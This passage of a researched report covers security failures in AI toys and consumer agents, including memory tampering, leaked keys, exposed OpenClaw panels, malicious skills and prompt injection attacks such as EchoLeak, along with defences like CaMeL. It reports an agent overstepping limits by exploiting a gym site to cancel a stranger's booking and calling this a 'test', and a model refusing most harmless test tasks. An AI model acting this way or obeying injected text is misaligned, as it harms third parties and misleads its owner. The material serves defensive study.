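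An altered memory is also harder to notice than a stranger's voice coming from a doll, which reveals the attack and which a parent can stop by switching the doll off. Restarting a robot would not repair a memory stored on the company's servers, and a parent who hears the robot say something odd may take it for an ordinary language model mistake. If parents could read and edit the memory, they could at least check it for changes.

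An attacker had less control over Eiliko than over Cayla, which repeated a stranger's words exactly. Eiliko's model generated its own words and sometimes refused to comply. Azdoufal changed only one robot, with its owner's agreement, and inferred that an attacker could make similar changes to all the others at once. This is plausible, since he could already read data from all of them, but nobody has tried it.

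Changing Eiliko's instructions was also a prompt injection, but Azdoufal did not have to hide the new text in an email or a web page. He could write where Energize Lab writes its own instructions, so training the model to distrust outside text would not have helped much. Eiliko needed the same fix as CloudPets, a server that checks who is making a request before letting them read or change a record.

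### Unsuitable answers are a different problem

A toy with no security flaws can still give a child dangerous or sexual answers. Murray and colleagues' 2025 test for the PIRG Education Fund was mainly about this kind of failure. FlowingData (2025) quotes their finding that the toys' guardrails varied and "at times, can break down entirely". One toy discussed sexual topics at length and brought up new ones, and two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) adds that some had few parental controls. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys in 2026, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. The $120 panda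 listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters grew less reliable as the conversation went on. A better password or a closed database would not have prevented these answers, because the toys were working as their makers had built them. The remedies are a different model, stronger filters, shorter conversations or no chatbot at all.

Retailers seem to have responded far more to the toys' unsuitable answers than to the open servers. On 23 November 2026, the campaign group Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's chatbot toys. By 2 December, Amazon had removed most of them. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo among the brands affected, but neither Bondu nor Energize Lab. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series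 of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the removals covered dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified in their tests, and that eBay had not yet followed. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a California law will soon ban the sale of such toys for four years.

Amazon moved much faster than it had over CloudPets. It now says that brands selling AI toys need prior approval and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay's Rachel Franz told Giella that it was unclear how this approval would work, and called for a transparent process designed with experts in child development. The process would also need security testers, because somebody who only talked to an Eiliko might have been satisfied with its answer about the stranger's car and learned nothing about who could read the conversation.

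## Rabbit r1, OpenClaw and Moltbook, 2024–2026: consumer agents with weak access control

Eiliko's servers let an outsider read what people had told a robot and change what it remembered about them. Agents made for adults had similar security flaws, and some could also send email, make bookings or run programs on their owner's computer.

### Rabbit r1: service keys in the code

The start-up Rabbit sold the r1 in 2024 as a pocket assistant that could act for its owner. Typical requests included ordering a pizza or telling a partner that you'll be late, according to 9to5Google. The device sent each request to Rabbit's cloud service, which would carry it out through the owner's accounts with companies such as Uber or DoorDash. 404 Media, a technology news site, described the r1 as essentially an Android app that passed requests to other companies' off-the-shelf services. The chief executive,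 Jesse Lyu, claimed 130,000 sales by June 2024, according to Barracuda's *API Keys, API Keys, wherefore art thou always leaking?* (2024).

Rabbit had written several service keys directly into its code. Software uses a service key to identify itself to another company's service. When the r1 had to speak an answer, for example, Rabbit's software sent the text to ElevenLabs, a text-to-speech service, with a key showing that the request came from Rabbit's account. Anyone else who holds such a key can do whatever it permits, which may include running up charges, reading stored records or changing settings. Careful companies therefore keep keys out of their code and give each one only the permissions it needs.

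On 16 May 2024 a group of r1 developers called rabbitude got hold of Rabbit's code and found keys for ElevenLabs, an old speech-recognition system on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Yelp's reviews and Google Maps. The ElevenLabs key was the most serious because it had full privileges, including access to the history of everything the devices had said. The group claimed that anyone with the keys could read every answer any r1 had ever given, change the answers of all r1s, replace their voice or disable them. Hello Barbie's app also had a built-in password, but Rabbit's keys opened accounts that served every customer.

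When rabbitude published its findings in June, Rabbit said on its Discord server that it had learned of "an alleged data breach" that day and was not aware of any leaked customer data. Rabbit immediately revoked the four keys but mishandled one, which briefly broke its text-to-speech service. The group then revealed that it had held back another key. To prove its access, it also emailed 404 Media journalists from internal Rabbit addresses.

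The group showed that an outsider could get into Rabbit's accounts, and Rabbit said it knew of no harm to customers. Both can be true, and neither shows whether anyone else had used the keys. The ElevenLabs history held the device's answers but not the owners' questions or their Uber and DoorDash logins. Still, a reader can often infer the question from the answer, and the group said that some answers contained personal information.

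Rabbit later blamed an employee for leaking the code. Emily, who spoke for the people who found the keys, told 404 Media that this was "a misdirect" because the keys should never have been in the code. Her argument was better, because a company cannot always stop an employee from leaking code, but it can store its keys elsewhere so that they don't leak with it.

Android Authority (2024) still described the flaw as open early on 28 June. Later that day, 9to5Google added Rabbit's assurance that it had replaced the keys, about six weeks after the group obtained the code. The replacement made the old keys useless but could not retrieve anything someone had already copied.

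### OpenClaw's sudden growth

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that week. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the number of installations visible to the company grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week.

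In February, Steinberger joined OpenAI and the project passed to a foundation that OpenAI supports. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort counted 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated that millions of people were running the software while very few were checking it for flaws. Fort's company sells automated security checks and so has an interest in saying this, but it also reported 15 flaws it had found in about two weeks.

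SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* points out that anyone who takes over an OpenClaw agent gets all the access its owner has given it, which may include email, calendars, chat accounts and smart-home devices.

### Control panels on the public internet

OpenClaw's gateway includes a web control panel for managing the agent, meant only for its owner. But some owners ran the agent on a rented cloud server or opened the gateway for remote access, which often made the panel visible to anyone online.

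MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports an early case from 25 January in which a security researcher found hundreds of exposed panels and could read the owners' credentials for connected applications and give the agents orders.

Researchers then began to count the exposed installations and got very different results. The security blog CyberDesserts compared figures from Censys and the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a much higher total. The most recent figure, from October, appears in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios story.

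| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations or panels | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| February, first report | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard |
| February, peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, from CyberDesserts |
| Late March | more than 500,000 | "live checks" cited in *ASTELD* |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys data, from CyberDesserts |
| October | more than 54,000 panels | Censys, from ClawBeat |

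The two March figures differ by a factor of eight. Counts depend heavily on how a scanner recognises the software. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found 24,034 installations by searching for the page title and 40,214 by searching for the site's icon, and that only 23,505 of the larger group showed an active control panel. One machine can also run several installations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* traces the 40,214 to 28,663 internet addresses. The figure of 63,070 seems the most reliable for March because every installation counted had answered a probe that day.

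Censys found that most of the visible panels still asked for a token, a secret string that works like a password. But a login may not help if the software behind it has a flaw. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4 per cent of the installations as vulnerable and said that many would let an attacker run programs on the owner's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's report of the same research gives 63 per cent, perhaps because that figure includes more kinds of weakness. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, though this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them.

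Researchers disagreed about whether the project or its users were responsible. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard said OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default. Censys said around the same time that by default it accepted them only from the computer it ran on. Both may have been describing real installations. According to the project's current documentation, ordinary installations are closed to the network, while container images, the ready-packaged copies that people often run on cloud servers, are open to it. *ASTELD* lists misconfigured containers, cloud hosting and the owner's choice among the causes.

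The count fell by about half between SecurityScorecard's peak and the end of March. CyberDesserts credits the warnings and news coverage, which seems plausible, but adds that closing a panel to the internet does not reduce what the agent can do. About half of the remaining installations were on Chinese cloud services. Chinese authorities had restricted the software in state enterprises and government agencies on 11 March, but this did not cover most private users.

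The number seems to have fallen only slightly since then, although counts of panels and installations are not strictly comparable. Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds had grown by 63 per cent in nine months, so OpenClaw did relatively well.

### Harmful skills on ClawHub

An attacker can also gain access to an OpenClaw agent through a skill its owner installs. Most skills come from ClawHub, the project's public catalogue. Once installed, a malicious skill has complete control over the agent's identity, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It can then act through accounts where the owner is already logged in.

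The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. Of these, 335 told the user to first install another program, which stole data from Apple computers. Unit 42 cites another firm, Bitdefender, which found that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed were malicious.

By 5 February the Chinese security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old, and that nobody checked the publisher's identity. The attackers gave their skills names resembling those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. The skills looked for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to owners' AI services.

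*MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar concentration in a sample of 703 malicious skills, 81 per cent of which came from two accounts. About 86 per cent used the fake-prerequisite trick, and only twelve skills tried to change the agent's goals, role or instructions. The early attackers were thus mostly spreading ordinary malware through a new kind of marketplace, and verifying publishers would probably have made this much harder.

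Digital Applied, a marketing and technology agency, reports that OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, to scan the catalogue, block malicious skills and put warnings on suspicious ones. But the catalogue nearly doubled in about three months, from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that nearly 78 per cent of the skills had neither a star nor a comment, so there was no visible sign that anybody had reviewed them. Of the skills whose text could be read, 85 per cent mentioned some powerful ability, most often running commands or using the network. Many useful skills need such abilities, so this doesn't make a skill dangerous, but it does make a review worthwhile.

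ClawHub showed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, one based on a language model, and one that looks for known patterns. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

Xiong and Zhang then had two reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The best scanner, which used a language model, caught 61 per cent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22 per cent. The reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so an owner should not treat a clean scan as proof that a skill is safe. These figures do not show that a quarter of ClawHub is malicious, because they describe a small pool of 276 skills and a reviewer's flag meant only a concern worth checking.

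### The project's fixes and its defaults today

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, including 150 in the last twelve days of February. The gateway and the chat channels that feed it accounted for the most advisories. A high count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, and Hello Barbie also had more published flaws than Cayla.

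In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) instead analysed evidence from users and developers in 162 Reddit posts and 180 issues from the project's tracker. Access control was the largest class of weakness, but they did not verify that each reported weakness was exploitable. Developers had closed 137 of the 180 issues by the time of the study.

According to Digital Applied, the OpenClaw project appointed the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly as security lead, published a threat model and set up a formal process for reporting vulnerabilities. In September 2026 it announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists 24 confirmed flaws, two of them high-severity and none critical, and says every actionable one was fixed. Some involved permissions that did not carry over correctly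 when the agent passed a task through several steps. The audit also showed why an agent should recheck permissions during long tasks, so that revoking access takes effect immediately.

OpenClaw's current defaults address many of the mistakes that toy makers made. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that the gateway requires a login and that setup creates a token even for use on a single computer. The gateway won't start if an owner opens it to a network without configuring a login. It also rejects blank passwords, and a built-in audit warns about any password or token shorter than 24 characters, whereas Spiral Toys accepted a single letter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who messages the agent on most chat services gets a pairing code instead of an answer, so the owner has to approve the contact first, a check that Cayla lacked.

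OpenClaw's defaults are weaker once somebody has gained access. Anyone who connects to certain parts of the gateway with the shared token or password gets full control, and the project advises people who do not trust each other to use separate gateways. In a copy of the documentation from May 2026, OpenClaw stated that the agent could run commands on its host without asking for approval, and called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Spiral Toys and many Bluetooth toy makers also gave user experience (UX) as their reason for leaving out checks. OpenClaw's choice is more defensible for an expert working alone than for a family that has connected its email. The project favours convenience over least privilege, and owners who want tighter limits have to set them.

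OpenClaw is still in active development. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the August version, which added shared cloud sessions, and *v2026.10.1* (OpenClaw, 2026) covers an October release.

### Moltbook: a social network with an open database

On 27 January 2026 Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents, many of them running OpenClaw, could post and vote. It became famous within days. Schlicht wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and said that AI had turned his idea for the design into a working site, a practice programmers call vibe coding.

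Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked at the site on 31 January and, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, found the fault within minutes. Moltbook used Supabase, a database hosting service that lets a website include a public key any visitor can see. This is safe only if the developer also sets rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anybody could read the whole database without logging in. CloudPets' databases had been just as open, but the consequences for Moltbook were broader because an intruder could also control the agents' accounts.

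Wiz found about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to identify themselves to Moltbook. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with an agent's token could act as that agent, for example by editing or deleting its posts. Wiz also found about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI keys. As with the r1, someone who got into one company's systems could then use accounts at others.

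Reports give different email counts. *'Moltbook' social media site for AI agents had big security hole*, a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, mentions more than 6,000 owners. Wiz separately counted 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up early for a planned developer product. Together these make roughly 35,000, so both figures are probably right.

The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so many fewer people were affected than the headline figure suggests. Moltbook did not limit how many accounts a person could create and could not distinguish an agent from a person with a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

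Outsiders could also write to the database, which Wiz confirmed by changing an existing post on the live site. Thousands of agents read Moltbook, so an attacker could have put instructions for them in a popular post, a large-scale prompt injection attack. Wiz did not report that anyone had done this.

Moltbook repaired the fault quickly but piecemeal. Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC and sent the details at 22:06. Moltbook closed the first tables to outsiders at 23:29 and more shortly after midnight, but at 00:31 Wiz found that it could still change posts. Moltbook blocked that 13 minutes later. Wiz then found more open tables, and Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00, just over three hours after the first message. Bondu had taken its whole portal offline within ten minutes of the full report and then worked on repairs, which is safer when nobody yet knows how far a fault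 extends.

Schlicht did not immediately respond to Reuters, but his team thanked Wiz for its report. O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security lead, had independently found the same fault. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed. Others may have copied tokens from the database, and closing it does not cancel those tokens. Wiz's timeline includes no step for replacing them. The public account of the exposure essentially ends with the February 2026 repairs.

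Wiz, which sells protection against this kind of error, traced the fault to one configuration setting and argued that the AI coding tools of early 2026 did not yet account for access controls on a developer's behalf. AI-written code cannot be the whole explanation, because Spiral Toys' databases were open years before such tools existed. Vibe coding let someone launch a popular site without writing, or necessarily understanding, the part that protected its users. A review by a person or another AI program could have found that the access rules were missing, and Fort's company was using AI to find flaws in OpenClaw during the same weeks.

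### The gym booking: an agent as the intruder

In the cases so far, outsiders got into a product or its maker's systems. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent got past the limits of somebody else's website while carrying out its owner's request. *An AI Hacked Into a Gym to Secure a Spot* (Dellinger, 2026) retells the story from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which first reported the incident and called it the first known Australian case of its kind.

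Andrew, who works for an AI company, asked his agent to book a class at his local gym. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, examined the gym website's code and found that it could book classes weeks before booking normally opened. It also found that the site didn't check whose reservation a user was cancelling. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a full class, so the agent cancelled the waiting-list reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. The agent described the cancellation to him as a test. When he told it to put the other person back, it replied that it could not.

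The gym had made the same kind of authorisation mistake that Hunt found at VTech and that Thacker and Joel found at Bondu. Those researchers looked at other people's records to confirm the fault and then told the company, whereas the agent used the gym's fault against a stranger. Andrew had asked for an ordinary booking and apparently said nothing about getting around the rules or removing other people.

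Nobody had taken over the agent or given it false instructions, so a stronger password for Andrew would have made no difference. A check on the gym's server would have stopped the cancellation, and so would a rule requiring the agent to ask its owner before changing anything that belonged to someone else. This makes OpenClaw's choice to let agents run commands without approval look riskier, because the person harmed had not chosen that convenience.

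Dellinger is somewhat suspicious of the story because Andrew's employer sells AI products and dramatic incidents can serve as advertising. The evidence also comes largely from Andrew's account and his agent's messages. But the article lists similar mishaps, including an OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta executive's inbox, and the key step at the gym required only a website that failed to check who was making a request.

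## Assistants that take orders from a stranger's words, 2017–2026

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation was acting for its owner, but an assistant can also act for someone else. It may obey any voice in the room without checking who is speaking, or it may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. The first problem is older than language models and became widely known through a hamburger advertisement.

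### The Whopper advertisement

In April 2017 Burger King broadcast a 15-second television advertisement aimed partly at viewers' Google Home speakers, which respond to voice commands. *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes a young employee who tells the camera there is too little time to list the ingredients of a Whopper. He then says the phrase that wakes a Google Home and asks it about the burger. Speakers near a television read out the burger's Wikipedia entry.

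Google Home could not yet tell one voice from another, although some Android phones could. Television had been setting off smart speakers by accident for months, and one news report led Amazon's Alexa devices to order dollhouses. Burger King deliberately set off Google Home with an advertisement that its president called "a cool way to connect directly with our guests", according to International Business Times' *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*.

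Google responded the same day. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that the speakers stopped reacting to the advertisement but still answered a person who asked the same question. Google had apparently blocked only that recording by registering the sound clip, as it did with its own commercials. That night Burger King ran a version with altered audio during two late-night talk shows, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017) quotes Burger King as saying that the new version worked every time.

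Meanwhile, pranksters edited the Wikipedia entry to say that the burger contained cyanide and toenails. Strangers therefore supplied both the question and the answer. The harm was limited because the speaker, like Cayla, only read the entry aloud. An assistant built on a language model may also act on the text it fetches.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers questions using an employee's email, documents and chats. In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security revealed a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, that let an outsider reach the same material by sending the employee an email.

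*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes an attack that began with an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot, which scanned the employee's mail in the background, followed the instructions, collected sensitive internal data, and concealed where the instructions had come from. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the data left the company inside a request that the attacker could observe. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Goldman calls this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

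Copilot had permission to read both the email and the confidential files, and the attacker needed no account or access, so a stronger password would not have helped. This is a nearly pure example of the confused deputy problem.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no attacks on them. Researchers demonstrated the flaw after spending about three months analyzing Copilot, and there are no known victims.

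Microsoft's repair took much longer than Bondu's. Aim found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found more problems around the same weakness in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the very high side, partly because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. The flaw was also technically harder to fix. Bondu could take a staff portal offline within minutes because customers did not need it, but Copilot's customers want it to read their email.

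Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. If the user had connected it to Gmail, a crafted email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or office network might have recorded nothing. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025, fixed it in early August and confirmed the fix in September. Again, there was no sign of real victims.

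### An invitation in the calendar

Google's Gemini assistant can read its owner's calendar, and anyone with the owner's address can usually send an invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that a stranger could get instructions into Gemini's input by writing them in the title of an event. The instructions had no effect until the owner asked about upcoming meetings, when Gemini fetched the stranger's title along with those of the real appointments.

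In one demonstration the assistant then opened a video call on the owner's phone. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies this attack as spyware because it ended with video of the victim streaming to the attacker. Other invitations made the assistant contact websites.

The attack worked only if the assistant retrieved the event containing the planted text, which was likely but not certain, and the attacker could not send further orders. The assistant could open apps only on Android, where the operating system allowed it to. Google introduced protections after the researchers reported their findings.

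Still, a stranger had to be near Cayla to listen through it. The calendar attacker needed only an email address, and the owner triggered the attack by asking the assistant an ordinary question. Least privilege would have limited the harm, because a calendar assistant that could not open other apps could not have started a video call.

### One attack on three coding agents

The next public case, from 2026, involves agents for programmers. On GitHub, programmers comment on one another's proposed changes, and some projects let an AI agent read the discussion and help. infosecge's *Comment and Control* describes how Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, compromised three such agents by placing instructions in these discussions. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The attacker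 did not need their own server or website.

One family of attacks worked on products from three rival companies, so one company's carelessness is unlikely to explain the weakness they shared. Rabbit's exposed keys and Moltbook's open database, by contrast, were mistakes that a competent rival could have avoided. Gruss had predicted the shared weakness when he told Goldman that EchoLeak came from a basic design flaw and could affect other agents. Aim sells protection for agents, so Gruss had an interest in saying this, but the GitHub result supports him.

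### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

SQL injection, which let the intruder into VTech's systems, has a reliable fix. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because the comparison can lead people to expect an equally reliable fix.

In a parameterised query, the programmer first sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and the visitor's text arrives separately to fill the gap. Because the database engine has already parsed the command, it can only treat the text as a value to look up or store.

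A language model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces into which software splits text, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can label the email as data, and David C cites work by Microsoft showing that such labels make injection harder. But the model has only learned to take account of the label, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

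David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate can hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's software has to give the model the whole CV, including the hidden sentence. A database can store a CV without interpreting it, but a language model has to interpret the CV to judge it.

For this reason David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whom it is acting for. A language model cannot make that check reliably, so developers should assume that someone will eventually confuse it, and should limit what it can do when that happens. In practice, they should ask what an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

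David C also recommends a rule from a discussion between Baibhav Bista and the programmer Simon Willison that a model should have only a party's privileges while it is processing that party's text. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because a stranger who sends an email has no right to search the recipient's files. But it would also prevent much useful work. A school has no right to write in a parent's calendar, so an agent that strictly followed the rule could not read the school's email and enter the dates of a trip. A practical design has to let the agent use some information from outside text without following instructions in it.

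The history of SQL injection is only partly reassuring. Researchers described it in the 1990s. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, after a decade of leaks, and then better defaults made such attacks rare. Even so, one breached VTech in 2015. Prompt injection could follow the same course and still have no complete fix.

### Training and detectors

Developers have tried to make the model itself more resistant, for example by training it to follow its user and ignore orders in documents. This has worked well against the older attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) ran 935 planted instructions from AgentDojo, a standard test that simulates an assistant's email, banking, travel and office tools. Only 0.2 per cent succeeded against an agent with no added defences, apparently because of its model's training.

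The researchers then planted false data instead of orders, and 49.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded. An agent that refuses a stranger's commands can still act on a stranger's false data. Similarly, the robot Eiliko defended false claims that had been written into its memory.

New wording also helps attackers. *The Devil is in the Context*, published in November 2026, compared several defences on attacks from an existing test and on newly generated ones. None of the old attacks worked, even against a recent model with no defence. The new ones worked 17.5 per cent of the time against both the undefended model and SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection. A perfect score on a familiar test may therefore mean only that the attacks are out of date.

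Detectors are separate programs that inspect incoming text and block or remove anything suspicious. In the planted-data study, the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 planted instructions, or about 35 per cent, and none of the 108 pieces of planted data. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Google had the same problem when it blocked one recording of the Whopper advertisement.

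Some detectors did better on the new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*. Two of them, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, each cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5 per cent. But the agent was far more useful with PromptArmor, completing 90 per cent of its tasks, compared with only 40 per cent with DeBERTa. A third detector, MELON, did no better than having no defence. All the attack rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests there were only about 40 cases, so a difference of one or two successful attacks should not count for much.

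### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to accept that the model may be fooled and design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little. The best-known example is CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It builds on Willison's idea of using two language models, only one of which has the power to act. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

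Suppose again that a parent asks an agent to put the dates of a school trip in the calendar:

1. A planning model sees the parent's request but not the school's email. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the dates, create an event.
2. A second model, in quarantine, reads the email and extracts the dates. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from outside, and before each action it can check a rule, such as one that forbids sending private data to people who have no right to see it.

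CaMeL guarantees that an instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the email. A malicious email could still supply a false value, such as the wrong date, and if the program contains a choice between two actions, the email may affect which one the software takes.

In the planted-data study, 23.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its normal mode. No attack succeeded when the researchers added rules covering data that reaches the agent's final answer to the user and ran CaMeL in strict mode, which treats more values as untrusted. Every other defence they tried let through between 22.2 and 50 per cent of the attacks.

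Peters-Gill and colleagues found a weakness when several agents work together. In their demonstration, one agent looked up job applicants in a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, with CaMeL protecting each one separately. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the right colleague, but also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy connects agents through separate channels for instructions and data, with software that keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel.

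They tested all this on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
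| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero without any protection may reflect the attacks in the test rather than an ability to resist every attack, and note that large trials with attackers who adapt their methods have broken every leading model. The zeros in the last column are more convincing because they fit how the design works. However, the team switched off CaMeL's optional rules on data and measured only whether a stranger could redirect the agents' actions.

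Agents using CaMeL complete fewer tasks because the planning model has to write its program before it sees what any tool returns, so it can't adjust when an email turns out to be a scanned letter or a search finds nothing. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. If that trend holds, this protection will reduce success rates less as models improve.

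*The Devil is in the Context* found a much greater loss of usefulness with CaMeL. The agent had the lowest attack rate in that study, 2.5 per cent, but completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had first added a full description of what every tool returns, which they consider a necessary part of using CaMeL. A company that skipped this step might well see a completion rate closer to 27.5 per cent.

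A model's own resistance to attacks can also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted AgentDojo, with no attack present. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. If so, ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

### The rates that laboratories report

Laboratories now publish success rates for attacks on their own models, but the rates are hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions, as Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt.

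Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic reported its largest safety gains for agents in resistance to prompt injection, and The Decoder gives the figures. OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports them as the share of attacks the model withstood, and the table converts them to the share that succeeded.

| Model | Test conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
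|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
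| GPT-6 Sol, October | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The Gray Swan test is the clearest evidence of progress because its results can be compared across models. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, failed 5.5 per cent of the time.

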